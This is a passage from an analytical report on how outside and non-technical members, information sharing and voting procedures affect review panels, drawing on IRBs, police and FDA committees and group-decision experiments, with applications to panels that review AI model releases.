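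Lidz proposed that the chair keep a checklist and that boards send some applications to highly specialised reviewers. He said a cardiologist reviewing a kidney study knows more than a sociologist but probably not enough to judge its risks. Similarly, an engineer on an AI panel who tests models for hacking ability may not be able to judge a test of biological knowledge. Lidz's remedies would give a panel more structure and more specialists, but not more members of the public.

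Candilis and colleagues also concluded from members' silence that smaller boards might do the same work equally well. That is plausible, but they measured who spoke, not the quality of the decisions. A quiet member may have read the file and found nothing wrong. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a lack of discussion may mean that a study is straightforward.

Some reformers instead want to give the public more seats. The National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight* describes recommendations from two US bodies that public members make up at least a quarter of each board, which would be at least four people on a board of 16. If members speak mainly when they have an assignment, four people without one may add little beyond support for each other. But cutting the board to five could leave a single nonscientist without that support.

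### Why feeling heard is weak evidence

Members give conflicting accounts of how boards treat them. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* reports a survey of 28 nonscientists on the review boards of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Of these, 89% replied, and nearly three-quarters thought that their main duty was to review the consent form. According to Eder (2023), in *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, they also reported that they contributed actively to decisions and that others on the board listened to them.

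Members at academic medical centres have been less positive. Eder cites studies in which nonscientists and unaffiliated members felt ill prepared to join the discussion and that colleagues did not respect them. In a survey of 32 such members, described in Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*, only 22% had received a formal orientation. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman interviewed 46 IRB chairs, directors, administrators and members between 2007 and 2009. He found confusion about whom community members represent, and many community members felt unable to contribute.

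Both sets of findings could be accurate. The NIH may prepare its nonscientists better, or people who think their job is to check the consent form may be satisfied when colleagues accept their edits. The NIH result also comes from only about 25 people.

Feeling heard is a poor measure of influence. A physician may feel heard because the chair thanked her for raising a concern, even if the chair then recommends the release unchanged. Or she may feel ignored because she doesn't know that the developers fixed the problem after the meeting. A survey of current members also leaves out anyone who resigned because nobody listened.

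Attendance is an even weaker measure, because an IRB cannot meet without a nonscientist. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* recommends checking minutes or recordings for voices that are always missing and regularly asking members whether they feel heard. These checks could help a chair notice a problem, but to measure influence, a panel would need to record each member's view before the discussion and compare it with the final decision.

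### What kind of outsider

A member's designated role may reveal little about their background. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining the board of Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, as a community member representing the public. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years, had represented scientists on IRBs for 25 of those years, and had once been based at Ochsner. He joined after talking to his physician, who headed the board.

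A study that counts Butcher as a community member is partly measuring the effect of another scientist, though he knew how trials go wrong and may well have been an excellent member. An AI company could similarly fill its outside seat with a retired machine learning professor who once worked there. The professor would be more independent than an employee but would probably overlook many of the same problems as the engineers.

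People in different professions seem to differ in what they care about. Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations* describes a survey in which a researcher named Rothstein asked 284 members of 27 IRBs to rate the importance of 11 issues. Nurses rated every issue as more important than any other group did. All the nurses, for example, called informing subjects of the risks "very important".

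This gives limited support to the case for variety, because someone who rates everything as more important may simply object more often. It would be stronger evidence of different knowledge if nurses had rated some issues higher than doctors did and others lower. The survey also recorded only what members think matters, and they may act differently in a meeting.

Eder reports that researchers who observed one IRB saw more members take part when the board reviewed social and behavioural studies than when it reviewed biomedical ones. The researchers suggested that members felt they had some expertise on social questions. If so, people who stay silent during a technical review may speak up when they know the subject.

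However, the board seemed to scrutinise social and behavioural research unusually closely, including projects with minimal risk. Some of the extra participation may therefore have produced false alarms. An AI panel could similarly scrutinise a chatbot's tone too closely if every member has an opinion on it but only two can follow the security tests.

Research since 2020 has not settled whether outside and non-technical members change decisions. Eder found that evidence about the quality and effectiveness of IRB reviews was still missing, and few of the 38 studies of board membership in the 2025 review examined how membership affects decisions.

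### Stanford's review of AI research

In 2020 and 2021, a mixed panel at Stanford University, the Ethics and Society Review, considered AI projects that a university AI institute wanted to fund. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), written by the people who designed and ran the review, describes its first year.

Researchers had to describe in writing how their project might harm society and how they would reduce that harm. At least two professors then read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. The panel's members came from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. Each reader scored the proposal from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned), and the panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. The institute made the final decision, but it released no money until the review was complete.

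| | Large grants | Seed grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Asked to respond or revise | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Eventually supported by the panel | 6 | 35 | 41 |

The panel did not recommend rejecting any proposals, so any influence it had was on how researchers planned to do the work.

One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers and which students the data would represent. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might neglect those most likely to drop out. In response, the researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing the tutors with diverse groups of students. They also promised to work with experts on educational equity.

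Researchers on a project to detect stress at work made a weaker commitment after their review. They acknowledged in their statement that oppressive employers or repressive governments could use the technology for surveillance, and the panel asked which design features would address those risks. The researchers explained how they would protect the data, but not what they would do about risks after someone commercialised the technology. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, though a company could copy the sensor and ignore the papers.

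In a survey of the 35 lead researchers on the seed grants, 58% of respondents felt that the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond or revise. All respondents were willing to go through the process again. About a third of the researchers did not reply, and Bernstein and colleagues did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand. They also note that a few had applied to the programme because it included the review.

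The small gap between 58% and 67% means that many researchers reported an influence even though the panel had asked them for nothing further. Some may have acted on the panel's written comments, which everyone received. Others may have changed their plans while writing the statement, before any panel member had read it. A panel of nine computer scientists using the same form might have achieved part of the effect.

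The Stanford study does not show which members raised which concerns. For example, the point about students who drop out requires an understanding of both machine learning and schools, and could have come from a computer scientist or a sociologist. The panel was varied but less independent, since its members were professors at the university whose research they reviewed. They wrote their first comments anonymously to avoid damaging relations with colleagues. The panel also had no community representatives, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

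### The West Midlands police committee

The committee that advises West Midlands Police in central England has more outsiders. The force has a laboratory that builds statistical and AI tools, for example to predict who will commit serious crimes. Since 2019 the committee has advised the chief constable and the elected commissioner who oversees the force on whether each of the laboratory's projects should go ahead or change, as set out in the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference as at 1 April 2019* (2019).

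The West Midlands committee's members include academics in law, computer science and philosophy, people with policing experience, and lay members. After a recruitment round in 2022, the commissioner's office provisionally offered places to four more people, whose expertise included medical ethics, human rights, social work and vulnerable women, according to the committee's minutes (West Midlands PCC, 2022). The committee only advises the chief constable, who makes the decisions.

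*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on the committee's minutes and interviews with 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the police or the laboratory, and ten representatives of local communities. Marion Oswald, who led the study, also chairs the committee and so has a stake in its reputation, but the study includes plenty of criticism.

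The clearest change was to a model that predicts whether an offender will move on to more harmful crimes within two years. The committee worried about the use of stop and search data, because police stop people from some groups disproportionately often. The laboratory then removed records of searches that had found nothing. A police interviewee said that dropping the data members were concerned about did not make the model less accurate.

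A second model was supposed to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife. Police told the committee that the model's predictions were 54% accurate, and the committee repeatedly said this was not good enough. The model turned out to contain a coding error, and its true accuracy was much lower. Police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

The committee insisted that a barely better than even chance did not justify sending officers to someone's door. That is a judgement about how many innocent people the police may bother in order to prevent a stabbing. In this case, the strict standard also protected the public from a technical error that nobody had yet noticed. The interviewees don't credit the committee with finding that error.

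The committee seems to have been less alert to a problem with the first model. In a 2022 evaluation, the model was 92% accurate overall, but only 38% of the people it flagged as likely to cause serious harm were flagged correctly, a lower share than in the original tests. Oswald and colleagues found no comment on this fall in the minutes of the meeting that received the evaluation or of later meetings. The minutes are not a full transcript, so someone may have raised it. Even so, the committee included computer scientists, and technical members are best placed to notice this kind of warning.

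Other interventions depended on careful reading. In 2020 the committee reviewed a national project on modern slavery whose developers had written that there were "no plans" to share its output with immigration authorities. The committee pointed out that this was not a commitment never to share it, according to the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020). The developers replied that they had meant to say the model was a police tool. AI companies also write that they have no plans to do certain things, and a lawyer on a release panel could usefully ask whether they are committing never to do them.

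The committee had met 20 times by July 2024, but no public document systematically records whether the police followed its recommendations on each project, so it is unclear how often they do. One member said that many projects had stopped after review, and a police interviewee could not recall ignoring any recommendation. But another member said the laboratory's revisions did not always address the problem, and a third said members could not see whether their advice made a difference.

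A committee may also influence proposals before it meets. A member of the laboratory described telling colleagues with a new proposal that nobody was willing to present it to the committee in those terms, and that they should think about how the committee would react. A recording of the meeting would not capture this. The IRB studies could miss similar influence, because a researcher may drop a risky idea after imagining what the board would say.

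The West Midlands committee is better evidence about outside experts than about the public. The community representatives Oswald and colleagues interviewed had no part in its work, and most had not known it existed. The committee now has a new name and a wider remit that includes large language models, according to the West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*.

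### What applies to an AI release

These two cases show that questions from people in varied fields can lead AI developers to change their plans. They are less informative about release decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because of timing. Stanford's panel reviewed projects before the work began, when adding a partner or a new test was fairly easy. Bernstein and colleagues chose that stage because researchers later become attached to their data and methods. A release panel sees a nearly finished model and can mostly ask for stronger safeguards, narrower access or a delay.

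Reviews can still change an outcome after the research is complete. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers on condition that their authors address ethical concerns and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). But a conference loses little by rejecting a paper, while an AI company may lose a great deal of money by blocking its own model.

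The uses of a frontier model are much harder to foresee than those of a police model. The West Midlands committee complained in 2021 that it could not judge a model's ethical impact without knowing how officers would use it. That model had one purpose and one user, whereas a general chatbot has millions of users, and a panel could spend its whole meeting on three or four of the ways they might use it. The committee also did not see some police projects again after they went live, so members couldn't check their predictions. An AI panel could avoid this by scheduling a second review a few months after release.

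How far this evidence applies also depends on the type of hazard. The Stanford and West Midlands reviews dealt largely with discrimination, privacy, surveillance and effects on jobs, which lawyers and social scientists know about. These reviews provide little evidence about whether such members would improve a decision under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers only catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. The most valuable non-technical member of that kind of panel might be a microbiologist. The evidence is more relevant to a company that also wants its panel to consider self-harm, bad medical advice or unfair treatment.

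### The missing experiment

Researchers could directly test the effect of outside and non-technical members by giving the same cases to panels with and without them, knowing in advance which cases are dangerous. GAO did something similar when it sent a study plan for an invented device to three IRBs, but it did not vary who sat on them.

To test this for AI, researchers could prepare 40 safety files and plant a hazard in 20 of them. Some hazards would be technical, such as a flawed test of hacking ability, and others would concern users, such as a therapy chatbot whose testers never spoke to anyone with an eating disorder. Half of the panels would have six engineers, and the other half would have five engineers and a physician. The panels would be the same size so that the researchers don't mistake the effect of an extra person for the effect of a different profession.

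The number of panels needed depends on how much the physician influences her colleagues. In the earlier example, six engineers catch about 59% of hazards. Five engineers and a physician catch about 78% if her colleagues always hear and follow her, but about 62% if she speaks up half the time and they usually ignore her. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 59% and 78% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 90 verdicts on dangerous files from each kind of panel. Five panels of each kind, each reviewing 20 dangerous files, would provide enough verdicts.

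Detecting the smaller difference would take about 4,000 verdicts from each kind of panel, or 200 panels of each kind. Both figures assume that verdicts are independent. In practice, a panel that overlooks a hazard in one file will probably overlook similar hazards in others, so the study would need to be larger. A modest experiment could therefore check the supporters' most optimistic claim, but finding no significant difference would not prove that the physician didn't help.

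The 20 safe files are just as important, because they would show whether the physician had only made the panels more cautious. The researchers would also need to make the safe files realistic, because a reviewer who knows that half the cases contain a trap will be more suspicious than one who sees a real hazard once a year.

In a third group of panels, the physician could lead the review of how people would use the system, since the IRB recordings suggest that an assigned role affects who speaks. Members of all three groups could also write down their concerns before the discussion, so that the researchers could separate hazards nobody noticed from those one person noticed but the panel failed to act on.

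## Do groups use what only one member knows?

A physician's knowledge can help a review panel prevent harm only if the panel uses it. Researchers can't tell from recordings of real meetings what members knew but didn't say, so psychologists run laboratory experiments in which they choose which facts each member receives. In these experiments, groups often fail to use facts that only one member has, even when those facts would change the decision.

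### A panel that agrees on the wrong answer

Suppose an engineer, a physician and a lawyer must decide whether to release a chatbot to everyone or to a small group of testers first. Five equally important facts bear on the choice.

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot passed every test in the safety file | Full release | All three |
| The previous version caused no reported accidents | Full release | All three |
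| The filter weakens in very long conversations | Small release | Engineer |
| People with eating disorders don't phrase requests as the testers did | Small release | Physician |
| A court has just held a rival liable for similar advice | Small release | Lawyer |

Suppose three reviewers are choosing between a full release and a small one. They all know the same two facts in favour of the full release, and each knows a different fact against it. Each reviewer therefore prefers the full release, but the five facts together favour the small one. If they voted without talking, they would unanimously make the wrong choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the right answer only by sharing facts that each holds alone.

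Sharing some of the facts may not be enough. If the engineer and the physician share theirs but the lawyer doesn't, the first two each know two facts on each side, and only the lawyer can see that the small release is better.

Shared facts also have more chances to come up. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact she knows. The panel has about a 78% chance of hearing a given shared fact (1 − 0.6^3), but only a 40% chance of hearing a given unshared fact and about a 6% chance of hearing all three unshared facts. On a panel of twelve, a fact that everyone knew would almost certainly come up, while a fact that one member knew would still have a 40% chance.

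### What the experiments found

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985, in an experiment where groups chose between political candidates. Each member's information made a weaker candidate look best, although the group together had enough to identify the strongest. Discussion mostly failed to correct the members' first impressions. Collins, in *Group decision making*, also describes groups with this kind of unshared information rarely choosing the best candidate.

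In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when key facts were unshared than when every member had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked longer and spent a greater proportion of that time on shared facts, but did not necessarily decide better.

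*'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two more results from the same meta-analysis. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56, which is large for this kind of research. The share of discussion spent on unshared facts was less strongly related to decision quality, with a correlation of 0.25. This suggests that, for a review panel, mentioning every member's facts matters more than discussing them at length.

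Stronger incentives do not seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate and gave every trait a score, so members had little reason to disagree about which traits were good. Groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Even when people hear a fact, they may not use it. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants misleading partial information about job candidates, then had them read a record of a discussion that included every fact. Most still failed to identify the best candidate, because they gave more weight to facts that fitted their first preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they exchanged everything they knew.

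These experiments probably exaggerate how often a real panel would fail. Researchers hand out the facts so that everyone starts with the wrong impression, and nobody knows how often safety files mislead panel members in this way. A physician on a real panel also usually knows that the engineers lack her years of experience. But her knowledge may be harder to pass on than a fact that a participant can read aloud, because she may have to explain why the way patients phrase a request matters.

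### Telling members who knows what

In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) tested a fairly simple change, which was to make it clearer to groups which members knew what. The groups exchanged more information and made better decisions.

Telling a panel what each member knows may work because people often don't realise that their knowledge is unusual. Cooper and McNair (2017) write in *The Science of Meetings* that IRB members who see themselves as having lower status may assume that their colleagues already know anything important. If the chair tells an AI panel that only the physician has treated people with eating disorders, the physician can no longer assume that the others know what she knows, and the engineers have a reason to ask her questions.

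Announcing each member's expertise takes almost no effort, but the chair would need to describe it narrowly to avoid encouraging the others to defer to that member on other questions. The announcement also helps only with knowledge the chair is aware of, and a member's most useful fact may come from a previous job or a family illness.

### Team diversity and performance

If diverse teams regularly made good use of what each member knew, they should outperform uniform ones. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They separated job-related diversity, such as differences in role or length of service, from demographic diversity, such as age, gender or ethnicity, and cognitive diversity, covering education, personality and values.

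| Type of diversity | Average correlation with performance | Range covering about 80% of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Job-related | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Demographic | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |

All three averages are positive but tiny. If diversity and performance both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.042 would mean that about 51% of teams in the more diverse half performed above the median, compared with 49% in the less diverse half. The demographic figure may be too high, because significant negative results seemed less likely to be published than positive ones.

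The wide ranges suggest that diversity helps some teams and harms others. Job-related and cognitive diversity were more positively linked to performance when the work was complex. Across all types of diversity, the correlation with performance was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. The link was also more positive in countries with less collectivist and less hierarchical cultures. But none of the factors that Wallrich and colleagues chose in advance to test explained as much as 5% of the variation, so a company could not use them to predict whether a particular panel would benefit.

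Joshi and Roh's earlier meta-analysis of 8,757 teams, *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, also found very small average effects. These doubled or tripled after the analysis accounted for industry, occupation and type of team. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues used data on 38,304 teams to examine how demographic diversity affects the way teams work. They expected diversity to help members exchange information but also to make them sort one another into groups, and they did find more sorting. Such opposing effects could explain why the average is so close to zero.

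These results are evidence against the general claim that varied teams perform better, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a varied panel notices more hazards. Nearly half of the results Wallrich and colleagues collected came from management teams, and the outcomes included profits and productivity. A team that stopped a dangerous product might do worse on both, at least for a while.

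The usual measures of diversity fit review panels badly, because a safety panel needs particular kinds of knowledge that an even mix of professions may not provide. The most common measure, the Blau index, is the chance that two members picked at random, with repeats allowed, belong to different categories. A panel of five engineers and one physician scores 0.28, while a panel of three engineers and three salespeople scores 0.5, even though only the first includes a physician.

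### One reviewer's ethics concern

When one reviewer at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, notices a problem with a paper, they can put it in writing and tick a box to flag the paper for ethics review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, which Kento Nishi and three colleagues published in September 2026, covers 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews of them. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of these papers, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

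Nishi's team read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers. In most of them, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical issues. The team chose these papers to cover different outcomes, so their reviews can't be used to estimate how common lone concerns are across all 2,498 papers. A lone concern may also be a false alarm, and the team did not judge which concerns were justified.

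Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the team found later versions of 446 of them.

| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly how the paper discussed it | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some of the 76 groups of researchers removed information that could identify people, and others added consent procedures or safety tests. They may have made some of these changes for other reasons, so the 17% figure could overstate the reviewers' influence. The figure could also understate their influence, because it leaves out projects that researchers abandoned after reviewers flagged them.

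In the histories that Nishi's team read closely, researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after rejection. The next conference's reviewers might never learn of the concern. The team recommends that researchers confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper.

The reviewer wrote the concern down where others could read it, so this isn't a hidden profile. The difficulty was getting anyone to act on it. An AI company could face the same difficulty if a physician objected to one version of a chatbot and different people reviewed the next. A list of unresolved objections, carried from one review of the product to the next, would help, although members would have to close old entries to keep it short enough to read.

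### Writing down facts before the discussion

Asking members to write down their views before they talk keeps those views independent. Cooper and McNair describe research in which people privately estimated the temperature and then discussed it as a committee. The average of the private estimates was nearly always more accurate than the committee's answer.

But averaging private judgements cannot solve a hidden profile. All three reviewers in the example would write "full release", and their agreement would make the wrong answer look safer. They need to write down the facts they know and their concerns, but not share their verdicts yet.

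Experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), summarised by Nicholson and colleagues, support this order. Of the participants who did not learn the other members' preferences, 61% solved a hidden profile, compared with only 28% of those who did learn them, even when one of the other members preferred the right answer. In face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% if they began with preferences.

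The main drawback is that someone has to spend time reading and combining the lists before the meeting. A panel also needs to be careful about asking for verdicts, because a member who writes one down may then defend it.

### Having the chair speak last

Chairs often hold back their opinions so that others will speak freely. Cooper and McNair warn that if an influential IRB member begins by calling a study approvable, others tend to vote for it without explaining their doubts, even if most had planned to reject it. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether having the chair speak last improves a review panel's decisions.

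The closest evidence comes from an FDA committee that reviews heart devices. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined the committee's split votes from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. If late speakers simply followed early ones, they should have ended up in the majority. One explanation is that the first speakers win over most of the committee before the later ones can make their case.

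If so, a chair who speaks last passes some influence to whoever speaks first. A panel could therefore change the speaking order at each meeting, or begin with the member whose expertise is furthest from engineering. A chair who speaks last may also raise something important too late for anyone to investigate. HBW Insight describes a proposal to have a neutral facilitator, rather than an expert chair, run FDA committee meetings. A facilitator would have less reason to push an opinion, but might not notice when a technical answer didn't address the question.

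### Voting at the same time

The best evidence from real panels comes from a change in how FDA's committees vote. Until August 2007, members announced and explained their votes one after another. Since then, they have voted simultaneously and explained their votes after seeing the result. FDA finalised its guidance on the change in 2008.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate how often members had copied one another. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Under the old system, members did so in 9% of votes, or about one vote per question on a committee of 11. Temporary members were more likely than permanent ones to follow the others, which is a reason for caution if an AI company invites a physician for a single meeting.

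Panos Markou and Tian Heong Chan think the change affected the discussion as well as stopping members from copying each other's votes. They argue that members have less reason to ask questions if they can hear others' votes before casting their own. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, they analysed transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. After the change, members spoke for more equal amounts of time and directed more of their questions to one another. The discussions also covered a wider range of topics, measured by how far apart the words were in meaning, and this wider range accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous votes.

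| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 45% | 26% |
| New drugs that committees recommended | 67% (78 of 116) | 72% (155 of 215) |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Approved drugs that later received a first boxed warning | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |
| Approved drugs whose boxed warning FDA later strengthened | 22.2% (6 of 27) | 18.2% (14 of 77) |

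The last three rows cover drugs that the committees recommended and FDA approved. A boxed warning is FDA's most serious warning on a drug's label, so a new one suggests that the committee missed a hazard. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs, so they did not become stricter. This is some of the strongest evidence that a panel's procedure can reduce missed hazards without causing more false alarms, although nobody can know how the rejected drugs would have turned out.

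Chan told Goizueta Business School that decisions by simultaneous voting are "more than twice as effective", citing the fall in withdrawals. But only 11 drugs were withdrawn, and the later drugs had spent less time on the market. In an analysis that allowed for time on the market, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. Every committee switched at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. Markou and Chan adjusted for conflicts of interest and other changes in membership, but something else may still have improved the committees' advice.

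The transcripts also provide rare evidence on how a panel's membership relates to its discussions. Committees had broader discussions when their members came from more professions or had served together more often. A larger share of consumer representatives seemed to have the same effect, but the evidence for this was weaker. These findings give some support to mixed panels, although a broader discussion is not necessarily a better one.

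Simultaneous voting takes little effort, and it doesn't have to be secret. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion. The main drawback is that a split vote gives the decision-maker less clear advice. Any vote can also reduce a complicated judgement to yes or no. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, wanted to move away from what he called "gladiator votes" and put more emphasis on the discussion, according to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*. *Deliberation and decisions in the IRB process* argues that IRBs should mediate disputes rather than vote, because voting weakens protection for research subjects.

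### Delphi-style rounds

In a Delphi process, members give their judgements and reasons anonymously in writing. A facilitator circulates a summary, and members revise their answers over one or more further rounds. Anonymity should help a physician whose colleagues would otherwise discount her opinion, and it lets an engineer change his mind without embarrassment.

The hidden-profile experiments suggest that the result of a Delphi round depends on what the facilitator circulates. If the summary in the earlier example gave only the verdicts, each reviewer would learn that the other two also wanted a full release and would become more confident in the wrong answer. If it listed every fact, all three could see that the small release was better. This is an inference from experiments on other procedures, since Delphi rounds do not seem to have been tested directly on panels that review AI releases.

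Delphi rounds are also slow, which matters if a panel has only a few days. Members can't easily question one another, and anonymity may hide that a comment about patients came from the only physician. A facilitator could label comments by field, but on a small panel everyone would then know who wrote them.

*Consilience* (2026) describes tests in which each model in a group of language models had a private clue, and the groups reproduced many of the same failures as human groups. A company that asks a group of models to pool the evidence to save time might therefore run into these failures. Giving one model all the members' facts would avoid that particular problem, provided the members had written them down.

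### Assigning someone to disagree

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. According to Nicholson and colleagues, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found in an experiment that this improved decisions but caused more personal friction. Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) had each member of a three-person group argue for a different candidate. The groups discussed more of the facts that only one member knew, but they did not make better choices.

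Real disagreement has a better record than assigned dissent. Brodbeck and colleagues (2002) found that groups with a dissenting minority exchanged more information and made better decisions. This may be because real dissenters have different facts or weigh them differently, while an engineer playing devil's advocate has only an engineer's knowledge. Assigned dissent could help a panel question a weak test, but it is a poor substitute for a member who has treated patients.

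Nicholson and colleagues tested a less confrontational method, based on an exercise called a premortem. Groups imagined that their decision had gone badly wrong and worked out why. In two studies of a hiring task, the method improved both information exchange and the quality of decisions. An AI panel could imagine that it had released a chatbot and a teenager had come to harm. But people can imagine a disaster for almost any product, so the panel would still need evidence before it blocked a release.

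### What would settle the question for AI panels

The proposed experiment with planted hazards could also test whether panels use what only one member knows, if researchers split the clues to each hazard among members so that no one could find it alone. Researchers could first check each case using the method in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). At least 80% of reviewers who see every clue should reach the right answer, and no more than 20% of those who see only one member's clues should. A case that misses the first threshold is too hard, and one that misses the second is too easy to solve alone.

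The researchers could then randomly assign panels to exchange facts first or verdicts first. If the difference were as large as in the face-to-face experiment, 40% against 7%, about 25 panels of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true rates were 23% and 7%, the researchers would need nearly 80 of each. To test whether a procedure gets members to share both alarming and reassuring facts, they could give one member an alarming fact in some of the safe files and another member the information that shows it is harmless.

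An experiment can't show how often only one member of a real panel knows a decisive fact. An independent researcher could study this by comparing sealed lists of members' concerns, written before each release decision, with the minutes and any harm that followed. If most serious concerns appeared on several lists, hidden profiles would be a minor problem for AI panels. If they usually appeared on one list and never reached the minutes, changing how the panel meets could help more than adding another member.

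## Does sharing a decision make reviewers less careful?

A panel member who expects five colleagues to read the same file may read it less carefully, and the panel can pool only what its members notice. In laboratory experiments, people often do less when others share responsibility for a task. Yet in breast cancer screening, a second reader finds cancers that the first reader missed.

### Bystanders and shared bets

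In the best-known experiments, researchers stage an emergency and record who helps. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others made people less likely to help, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, when the attacker was present, and when the bystanders were not strangers. This is probably because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and feel more urgency.

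In an earlier experiment by Fischer's team, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to the British Psychological Society, when the man was small, 50% of people sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another apparent participant. When the man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

Philpot (2020) points out that even if each person is less likely to help when others are present, the chance that someone helps could rise or fall. If two people each had a 6% chance of helping, independently of each other, the woman would get help about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for one person alone. But if each had a 40% chance, she would get help 64% of the time, compared with 44% for one person alone. So a second person could make help less likely when the danger seems minor and more likely when it is obvious.

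Most hazards in a safety file, such as a weak test on page 140, don't look like emergencies, so the results for the small man may be the better guide to how a panel would behave. But panel members know one another and have accepted a duty to look for hazards, whereas the bystanders had no such role.

People may also share decisions because it protects them. In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) tested this with two online experiments of 125 and 496 participants. In each round, participants chose whether to bet alone or as one of five voters, then picked one of two lotteries. The other four votes came from people who had played earlier.

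Participants who had just lost alone were more likely to join the group in the next round. People also tended to leave the group after it lost, so some of this was a habit of switching after a loss. About half of the participants almost always made the same choice, whatever happened. When people voted in a group, though, the lotteries' expected winnings and the prospect of regret influenced their choices less than when they chose alone.

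Taking less care can be a reasonable response to having less influence. If a panel member has four colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, her vote decides the majority only when they split evenly, which happens in about 26% of cases. She therefore has less reason to study the file. Sharing decisions also had a benefit in the experiments. People made worse choices after losing alone than after winning alone, but group losses did not have this effect.

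### Two people checking the same machine

Checking an automated system is closer to a panel's work than rescuing a stranger is. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to compare an automated system's diagnoses with the raw data. Some participants did this alone, while others believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only their joint performance would count.

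| Who checked | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| Each member of a pair | 85 (59%) |
| Both members of a pair together | 125 (87%) |
| Two people who each check as often as someone alone (calculated) | About 137 (95%) |

The pairs' total of 125 was not significantly higher than the 112 for a person working alone. People in pairs checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more.

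Yet the paired participants did not report feeling significantly less motivated or less liable for the result. This supports the idea that people can feel responsible without checking the work carefully. If an AI company asked its panel members whether they took the job seriously, it might get reassuring answers from people who had read only half the file.

Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), tested whether expecting individual feedback keeps people careful when they share a task. People who shared the task and expected only a joint evaluation found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as those working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

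A review panel could copy this by telling members that someone will later compare each person's notes with the hazards that emerge. But the participants had a short, repetitive task, while panel members may work on one file for days and then question each other about it. Individual feedback might matter less to people who already have to defend their views to colleagues.

### Why a second reader finds more cancers

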